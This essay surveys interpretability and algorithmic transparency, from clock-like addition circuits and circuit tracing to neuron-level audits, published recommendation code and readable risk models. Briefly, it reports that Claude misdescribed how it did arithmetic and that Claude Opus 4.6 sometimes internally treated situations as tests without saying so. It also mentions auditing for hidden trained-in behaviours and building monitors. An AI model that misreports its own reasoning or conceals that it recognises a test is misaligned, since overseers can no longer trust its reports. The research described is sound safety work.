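The method turned out to be like reading a clock. On a clock with 12 hours, nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network does this in three steps:

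1. It turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which determines how many times the numbers go round the circle.
2. It multiplies these values to get the position of the sum, because $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, and a similar identity gives the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

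A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by eight about 1.4.

Nobody could have seen this in the raw weights. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the values in the network's table of numbers rose and fell regularly, so they applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only a few frequencies stood out. They then checked the later stages for the same frequencies and found that about 85% of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single one. The formula for the scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output. They also tested the explanation by removing the five frequencies from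 the output, which made the network fail. When they instead removed everything else, the network did slightly better than it had originally.

This is strong evidence that a network's weights can contain a method that people can understand. But the researchers already knew what function the network computed, because they had chosen it, and they knew enough mathematics to recognise sines and cosines. Their explanation is also approximate, since it leaves out the remaining 5%. And it took all this work to explain a network whose task can be written in one line of ordinary code.

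The explanation also doesn't carry over to every network that does the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks and found that some also place the numbers on a circle but then take the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of nine and five is at 210 degrees, and the midpoint of one and one is directly opposite, at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to two o'clock, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, like a cut through a pizza.

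The pizza method fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, as ten and four are. Their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet, so it can't be used to work out the sum. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks that use this method compensate by combining several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

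Zhong and colleagues could shift a network from one method to the other by changing how much it relied on attention. Someone who looked only at the first stage would see a circle in both cases and might conclude that both networks work like clocks. A familiar pattern in the weights is therefore not enough to show how a network works, because the later steps may differ.

### Tracing circuits in language models

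For large language models, no one knows in advance what method to look for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a technique for finding out what method a model uses. They first train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of millions of features that are rarely active and mostly easy to label. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the next word. They then delete the weak connections, group similar features by hand, and draw the result as a graph. Finally, they change some of the features in the real model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

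A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the technique to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum while another determines that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model incorrectly said that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

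The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only part of what the model did. The best substitute models chose the same next word as the original only about half the time, so each graph needs correction terms that a reader can't interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain why it focused on one word rather than another. The researchers selected short prompts, so the figure of a quarter may overstate how much of a long conversation they could explain.

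Circuit tracing may work directly on a model's own neurons, without a substitute for them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through neurons and found them as sparse as circuits traced through the features of a sparse autoencoder. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. They also found small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital.

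### Are single neurons readable after all?

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the evidence for superposition, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, the new account of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Cammarata also now argues that the concept of a car was not hidden among unrelated dog neurons in an image network, as another famous case seemed to show, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

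People could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of that image network, InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so a single car neuron stood for many kinds of car.

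For language models, Cammarata's estimate comes from an audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, which counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then. One tool classified a neuron for the Titanic as having unrelated jobs because it analysed only the preceding text, and not the word the neuron was often predicting, "boat".

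Some neurons also develop new functions from old ones during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find this combination arbitrary. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on whether such a neuron counts as having one function, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

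A companion paper a month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the claim more precisely on a model that sends each piece of text, or token, to a few of its many sections, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. This test is easier than the 95% suggests, because the alternative was random text, and even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A harder test replaced the neuron's activity with activity simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

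At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in an open Llama model responded to questions about two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In both cases, the neuron made the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable.

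These percentages measure different things. A neuron can serve two unrelated functions in different contexts without ever serving both at once, so the 1% figure is compatible with many more than 1% of neurons being polysemantic. But together the results are good evidence that the concepts in a network are less entangled than researchers believed in 2023, and that finding them may not require a complicated second network.

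Readable neurons may not make a readable model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of zeroing weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even perfect ten-word descriptions of those 286,000 neurons would total nearly three million words for a single token, and would still leave out how the neurons affect one another.

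Other researchers doubted that the essay had shown as much as its title suggests. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what almost every neuron responds to and still understand very little of how the model uses those neurons, just as someone can follow every question in a huge decision tree without understanding the tree as a whole.

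A description of a neuron based on ordinary text may also fit almost every response researchers have observed and still fail on an unusual prompt. This matters because one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had observed it, as testingthewaters recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire's two papers. The safest conclusion is that neurons are a good place to start, and the hard part is explaining how thousands of them work together.

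### Giving up on a complete account

The companies that have done most of this work have lowered their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long tried to explain models completely by breaking them into parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

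Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Investigators also need to explain a model's misbehaviour soon after it happens, so they can't wait for a full theory of the model.

Some of the new tools translate a model's internal values into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of these values in words and another to rebuild the values from the description. If the rebuilt values are close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its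 output. But the training rewards only accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Lindsey writes that Anthropic is basing monitors on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Partial understanding of neurons can also be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours trained into a model. An auditor checking a model for a particular fault may not need to know how the rest of the model works.

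### Networks written to be read

One could write a network's weights by hand, giving each a purpose from the start, instead of trying to explain the weights that training produces. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did this for tiny networks in the 1940s. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the weights. An agent writes a program to set the weights of a small transformer, counts how many test questions the transformer gets right, and revises the program. The rules forbid any training, and another agent checks for violations.

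On 13 tasks with known methods, such as sorting and multiplication, every transformer written by Claude Opus 5.5 answered all the test questions correctly. The agent usually put a textbook algorithm into the weights. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it repeatedly replaces the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A - B|,\ \min(A, B))$. Starting from 48 and 36, this gives (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12) and finally (0, 12), so the answer is 12. ReLU units are well suited to this, because

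$$|A - B| = \max(0,\ A - B) + \max(0,\ B - A), \qquad \min(A, B) = A - \max(0,\ A - B)$$

The agent built the whole network from a block of three such units, repeated 1,000 times.

Mehta and colleagues also devised a test of whether these networks are readable. One agent describes the network in at most 200 words, and a new session of the same agent rebuilds it from the description alone. The rebuilt networks were perfectly accurate on all 13 tasks, but an agent that knows how to sort could write an accurate sorting network without any description. The size of the networks is better evidence that the descriptions conveyed the particular design and not only the task. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, whereas networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

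The test is a stricter version of simulatability, because the reader has to reproduce the whole function, not just one output. But the reader was a language model with expert knowledge of transformers. Two hundred words are enough to describe an algorithm that the reader already knows, but a rejected loan applicant might learn nothing from the same description.

Language tasks were harder for the agents. They did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of four standard tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive, but not on deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The best network for reviews matches them against 1,515 handwritten word patterns and reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". A 200-word description cannot list all these patterns, so a rebuilt network has to use patterns of its own. On the language tasks, the rebuilt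 networks' outputs had an average correlation of 0.74 with those of the originals, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. The rebuilt networks were only 1.4 points less accurate than the originals, which shows that two networks can perform about equally well while disagreeing on many cases.

On current evidence, stronger agents seem unlikely to find compact rules for anything like a general language model, although agents are improving quickly. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters when Opus 5.5 wrote them and 100,000 when the weaker Haiku 5.5 did. This improvement may not carry over to language, because the algorithmic tasks are easy to write down only because people had already solved them, and nobody has such a solution for language. The networks for language tasks stopped improving after about three quarters of the attempts and stayed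 near 190,000 parameters, even though each of them did only one narrow task.

Readable networks may be useful sooner in science. Mehta and colleagues had agents write a program that turns photographs into features, such as the direction of edges and the curvature of outlines, that can be used to predict activity in the visual part of the brain. The program uses 14 kinds of computation, and it predicted the responses of people it had not been developed on better than any of seven older readable models. A scientist can state what each of the 14 computations does. But the program produces 9,996 features, which a linear regression then weights separately for each place in the brain. It is hard to tell which features matter at a given place because the regression formula has thousands of correlated inputs.

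## What do source code and the training algorithm reveal?

Mehta and colleagues' agents set their networks' weights directly. Almost every other network gets its weights from a learning algorithm, which a developer can publish in a few lines. "Showing the algorithm" literally means showing these lines, and how much they reveal depends on the type of model.

### When the learning algorithm settles the result

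For linear regression, the learning algorithm reveals nearly everything to a reader who also has the data. Least squares has a closed-form solution, which is a formula that gives the weights directly:

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Each row of the table $X$ contains one past case, starting with a 1 for the base price, and $y$ lists the outcomes. The inverse exists if no column of $X$ is an exact combination of the others, the condition given earlier for a unique solution. Anyone with the data can then compute the same weights with any correct software.

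If the condition fails, the algorithm does not determine a single result. With only the first two houses from the earlier example (1,500 square feet with three bedrooms and 2,000 square feet with four), the formulas price = 200 × area and price = 100,000 × bedrooms both match the prices exactly. For a house of 2,500 square feet with four bedrooms, the first predicts 500,000 dollars and the second 400,000. Both formulas fit equally well under least squares, so the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties.

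Logistic regression has no closed-form solution, but if its inputs meet the same condition and no weighted sum of them perfectly separates the two outcomes, every correct fitting method finds the same weights. The usual algorithm for decision trees also gives a definite result, because it picks the best available question at each step. But changing a few training cases may change the first question, and with it every question below.

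Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. The procedure starts from random weights and adjusts each weight $w_i$ over and over:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

The loss $L$ measures the network's error on the current example. The derivative is the rate at which the loss rises as $w_i$ rises, and the learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. In simplified code:

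```
w = random_start()
for x, y in data:
    w = w - rate * gradient(loss, w, x, y)
```

These three lines could train a credit model or a spam filter, depending on the network and data. Even when both are fixed, the code doesn't determine which function the network learns, because the starting weights are random.

A network with one unit shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the network computes $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0,\ wx)$ and is trained on a single case, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. If $w$ starts at 0.1 and $v$ at 0.5, the output is 0.05. One step raises $w$ to 0.195 and $v$ to 0.519, and after enough steps the output approaches the correct answer, 1. If $w$ starts at −0.1 instead, the unit outputs zero. A small change to either weight makes no difference to the error, so both derivatives are zero and training never changes the weights.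 Large networks have many units and usually still work if a few fail this way, but their starting weights still influence their final weights.

Training code reveals what the designers chose. In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018) explain that designers usually decide a system's inputs and possible outputs. An auditor might therefore see from the code that a crime model predicts arrests rather than crimes, or that a lender's training procedure penalises a missed default five times as heavily as a wrongly refused applicant. That weighting would be hard to recover from the fitted weights alone.

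### Why full access may not explain training

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the term "learning opacity" for our lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training. This is close to the absence of what Lipton called algorithmic transparency. They compare training to complex natural systems, in which small differences can grow, the parts influence one another, and the surroundings affect the outcome.

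Their evidence on starting weights comes from two older studies. Glorot and Bengio (2010) drew starting weights from uniform distributions that differed only in their range. With one common type of unit, the choice of range changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points. He et al. (2015) compared two bell-shaped distributions with different spreads and found that one network learned when its starting weights came from one distribution but not the other. Stein and Raidl admit that it is debatable whether such differences count as small. The studies changed the distribution from which the weights were drawn, whereas sensitivity in the natural sciences usually means sensitivity to a slightly different starting value.

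In the one-unit network, the step for $w$ depends on the current value of $v$, and the step for $v$ depends on $w$, so each change alters the next one. In a large network, every weight can affect the step of every other. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback is one reason nobody has a usable formula for the weights of a realistic network after a given number of steps. Researchers have to generalise from experiments, which have weaknesses too, such as designs that favour the result the researchers hope for.

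A trained model depends on both the content and the order of its training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with regular ones (squares, circles and equilateral triangles) and switching later to more varied ones. How well the network did on new pictures depended on when they switched. In another experiment, Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for people to see, and the trained model's answers reversed on 16 of 30 test images.

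Stein and Raidl point out that developers already have complete access to the learning algorithm, code, settings and data. Together these describe the training process exactly, whereas a weather model only approximates the weather. Developers still often can't predict what a change will do until they have run the training. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without the properties that make it opaque would no longer be the same kind of learning. They add that looking for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable algorithms from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

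The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. Glorot and Bengio traced slow learning to units stuck on a flat part of their curve, where the weights barely move. They and He's team then worked out better ranges for the starting weights, which became standard defaults. Stein and Raidl cite these studies as evidence of opacity, but the studies also reduced it. Koh and Liang found their altered image by calculating which change would do the most damage, which they could do only because they had full access. They also retrained only the last layer of the network, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression, so the example applies as much to traditional models as to networks.

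Complex systems can also be easier to understand at a coarser level. In Stein and Raidl's example, nobody can follow every hunt between predators and prey, but equations describe how the two populations rise and fall. They suggest that a similar approach might work for training. Nanda and colleagues had already done something similar for the small network that learned to add, showing that the general method was developing inside it well before its answers to new sums improved. Kroll (2018) goes further in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable because people can always study a system's design, goals, inputs and outcomes.

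The claim of irreducibility is most plausible for individual weights, which probably no one will ever predict without running the training. That matters little to a rejected loan applicant, who is affected only by the finished function, but more to a developer who wants to know whether retraining will remove a fault. An auditor with the code, the data and the starting weights can also repeat the training to check that the model came from the data its makers declared, although rounding on different hardware may prevent an exact match.

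### The algorithm, the code and the run

Published code can leave important things unknown even when people wrote every rule in it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others.

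Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew exactly what calculation they wanted. When they ran it in two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. They had functional transparency without structural transparency. A climate model may lack functional transparency because programmers have added many small fixes that make it work but have no basis in theory.

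Creel's concept of functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the learned rule. For a neural network, the part we don't know is the learned rule, even when we can trace every calculation.

Some faults arise only when a program runs, so reading its code can't reveal them. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon. Even the shortest regression can have such faults. If a lender's system counts three missed payments for an applicant who missed two, the algorithm, code and formula are all correct, and only a record of that applicant's case shows the error. The zeros that hospitals entered for unmeasured heart rates were the same kind of problem.

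Creel also includes risk scores that use the number of previous arrests, in places where the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct. This example fits the category only loosely, because a perfect record of the run would contain the arrest numbers but not how the police produced them.

### Proving that a rule was applied

Many legal scholars have called for source code to be disclosed when computers make decisions about people. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosure is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

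Access to source code is often insufficient because experts overlook faults in code they can read. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, came from a common programming error. The code was public, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and even commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. There is also a theoretical limit, since no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Regressions and trees are simple enough that this limit does not apply to them, but it may apply to the larger systems that use them.

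Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine learning system's source code shows the learning method but not the learned rule. Some systems also update that rule after every decision, so any published version is immediately out of date. A person who has read the code still can't tell whether the decision-maker used it in their case.

Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove certain facts about a secret rule. The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is a short string of characters that anyone can compute from a file. It reveals nothing about the file, but once it is public, its maker can't swap the file for another without detection. For the credit formula, the steps might be as follows:

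1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes commitment $A$, which seals the formula with its weights.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitment $B$, which seals the inputs, and commitment $C$, which seals the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that lets anyone verify that the formula in $A$, applied to the inputs in $B$, gives the decision in $C$, without revealing any of them.
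4. If someone challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to open the envelopes.

Everyone can then see that the lender fixed its rule in advance and used the same one for all applicants. The lender could also prove that a score would not change if the applicant's sex were different. Nobody has to read the formula for this, so the method works in principle for a neural network as well as for a regression, although it can take a lot of computation.

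Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the American diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Programming errors led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery, and some applicants suspect that the government picks the winners. Publishing the code would not resolve that suspicion, because the program takes random numbers from the operating system, so nobody can repeat the draw. Publishing the entries would reveal applicants' personal information. Kroll and colleagues propose generating all the random numbers from one starting number that no interested party controls, and proving that the draw followed from it. They acknowledge that proving nobody added invented applicants is harder.

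As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, the method is better at showing that a rule was followed than that the rule is good. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, objects that a judge who checks such a proof learns only that the "computer says yes" or "computer says no". The proof also doesn't establish that the inputs are correct, and it gives people harmed by a bad rule nothing they could use to contest it. The objection about inputs is weaker in the credit example, since the lender could give each applicant the key to their own envelope $B$, and the applicant would recognise a wrong number of missed payments. But the applicant still wouldn't know which input had led to the refusal. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that bias often originates in society rather than in the code, so technical guarantees can't replace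 checks on a system's actual effects.

### What X published

In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, the social network X published code for the recommendation system that decides what posts each user sees. It published code for the system again in 2026. These releases offer a test of what outsiders can learn from code.

The code Twitter released in 2023 did not show how to rank posts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, models learned the ranking from data on how users had responded to earlier posts, and the company released neither the models nor the data. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that key settings and lists of inputs were also missing. In Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023), a former Twitter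 executive said that code without the users' data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".

Readers did find, though, that the code multiplied the scores of posts from verified users, and Twitter had begun to sell verification. Elon Musk, the owner, had already announced this advantage, but the code was evidence of it. One researcher suggested that if the boost counted as paid promotion, regulators might require Twitter to label the posts as advertisements.

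On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code that selects both ordinary posts and advertisements within a week, and to repeat this every four weeks. The release followed on 20 January. It describes a model named Phoenix, based on the design of the Grok language model, that predicts how a user will react to each post. The system then adds the predictions up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

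Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a reaction, such as a reply or a block, and $w_i$ is the weight of that reaction. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the release omitted the weights' values, Phoenix's parameters, and its training data. Readers could see that a reply counts in a post's favor and a block counts against it, but not how much each counts.

The omitted weights can determine which post ranks higher. Suppose Phoenix predicts a 10% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a block for one post, and 4% and 0.1% for another. If a reply has a weight of 1 and a block has a weight of −5, the posts score 0.05 and 0.035, so the first, more provocative post ranks higher. If a block has a weight of −10 instead, they score 0 and 0.03, so the second post ranks higher.

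The weights in the sum and the parameters of Phoenix were both secret. Publishing the weights would have been enough to let anyone understand the sum, because it is a linear formula. Publishing Phoenix's parameters would have let researchers run the model and test it on posts of their choice, but not understand it by reading them.

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that the code was "redacted", like the 2023 version, and gave only a pretense of transparency. The new code reveals less than the old in one respect. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the documentation, which says that the company had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. Anyone who reads the code can see a hand-written boost for verified users, but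 not a similar preference that a network has learned from data, because learning it doesn't change the code.

An update on 15 May 2026 added a version of the system that outsiders can run from start to finish, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation published with the code. Running a program can reveal much more than reading it, but the results apply to the real feed only if the program uses the same weights and settings. The update also added components for advertising, which suggests that the January release was less complete than Musk had promised.

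*The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes how one developer who read the code found a step that guesses the user's gender and records a confidence level for the guess. The finding gives a regulator or journalist a reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether the guess ever changes what a user sees. Determining that would require the model or an experiment on the live system.

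### What disclosure can catch, and what it costs

As the verified-user boost and the gender guess show, source code can reveal that a system uses a particular input or that a company's description of it is false. Other records may be more useful for finding errors. Hicks describes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose faults made money appear to be missing. The Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches or made them cover the apparent losses. It had a log of known errors in Horizon but did not disclose it, and no single defendant could show that the system was unreliable. A group of them then sued together and forced disclosures that proved it was. The decisive documents recorded what had gone wrong in practice, which is closer to Creel's run transparency than to a printed algorithm.

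Organisations usually give two reasons for secrecy. One is that people will game the system. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax authorities, whose warning signs would stop being useful if tax cheats knew them. People are already trying this with X's code. The *x-algo* project, based on the May release, turns an analysis of the ranking into a "growth toolkit" for people who want their posts to reach more users. The toolkit may not work, but people who post for a living have a reason to try it.

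Disclosure helps people game a model most when they can easily change an input without changing the real risk. For example, borrowers can request higher credit limits that they don't intend to use. Income is much harder to manipulate. An applicant who reads the credit formula and starts to pay on time isn't gaming the model, because paying on time reduces the real risk.

The other reason is trade secrecy. A competitor could copy a published scoring formula without paying for the research behind it, and companies might then invest less in such research. But competitors could also improve on the formula, which would benefit the public.

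In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that both drawbacks are real but warn against relying on an organisation's own claims about them. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can pursue their own interests unobserved. They treat the public as the principal, and the companies and authorities that make automated decisions as its agents. An agent with a poor or biased system has the same reason as one with a good system to claim that disclosure would enable gaming or expose trade secrets, and secrecy prevents the public from telling which kind of system an agent has.

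They therefore propose starting with information of little use to cheats or competitors, namely how often a system errs, in which direction, and for which groups. If a lender wrongly refused 20% of reliable applicants from one group and 5% from another, it would have to disclose more unless it could justify the difference. The further disclosure need not be public. A regulator might see the full formula, while applicants see the inputs that affect them and everyone else sees a description of the training data. Cofone and Strandburg argue that once such partial disclosure is an option, complete secrecy is justified in far fewer cases.

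This is more practical than a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and it works for models that nobody can read. Its weakness is that someone has to know the error rates. A lender finds out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. To measure those errors directly, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and accept the losses.

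## Is it better to build a readable model or to explain an unreadable one afterwards?

Error rates measure how often a model is wrong, but they don't explain why it rejected a particular applicant. When nobody can read the fitted function, its users can replace it with a readable model, keep it and add post-hoc explanations, or rely on tests of its behavior.

### Rudin's argument for replacement

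The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of replacing black boxes with readable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The case for this rule is that post-hoc explanations are unreliable and that readable models are often just as accurate.

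Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. It can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation explains an answer the original didn't give in the other 10%, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

Even when an imitation gives the same answers as the original model, it may calculate them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS calculates without it. Similarly, predictions in an earlier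 example varied with body mass index although the formula left it out.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's output, but they don't show how the network used those parts. For one photograph of a dog, the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

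The claim that explanations must be wrong somewhere is true only of explanations that imitate the whole model. On the earlier scorecard, for example, a missed payment and a low income were enough for refusal. That explanation is much shorter than the scorecard but exactly true of it. Rudin's objection is strongest against imitations of the whole model, which are common.

Rudin reports that simple and complex models are often about equally accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team won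 a prize by submitting a readable additive model instead. Rudin found no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes.

Rudin also has two practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, but many may not know it's left out because they can't see the formula. Publishing the formula would solve that problem, but a shorter formula is needed to reduce data-entry errors, because COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

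### Three rules against 130 questions

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested how short a formula could be. Their algorithm, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it removes errors on at least half a percent of the training cases. The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time and abandons a partial list once it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list so far. When nothing is left to try, it has proved that its list is the best one possible from the conditions it was given. One of its lists predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years:

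1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts and ran ten tests, each time training CORELS on nine parts and testing it on the remaining one. The resulting lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests. Eight other methods, including random forests, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from CORELS.

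The comparison gives CORELS a slight advantage because it learned from the county's own records, whereas experts designed COMPAS for wider use. Neither is very accurate. Of these people, 46% faced a new charge, so always predicting "no" would be right 54% of the time. But if three rules do as well as a 130-item questionnaire, the questionnaire's length is hard to justify.

The short list is not automatically fair. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones, although race is not among its inputs. Angelino and colleagues point out that black defendants in these data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes against 2.6). Because the list has only three rules, anyone can see how such differences affect its predictions. They can also see that it predicts reoffending for every 18-year-old man, even one with no record, and can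 argue about whether a court should accept that.

COMPAS is also an odd example of an unreadable model, because people can't read it due to secrecy rather than complexity. According to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if the company published it.

### Many models that fit about equally well

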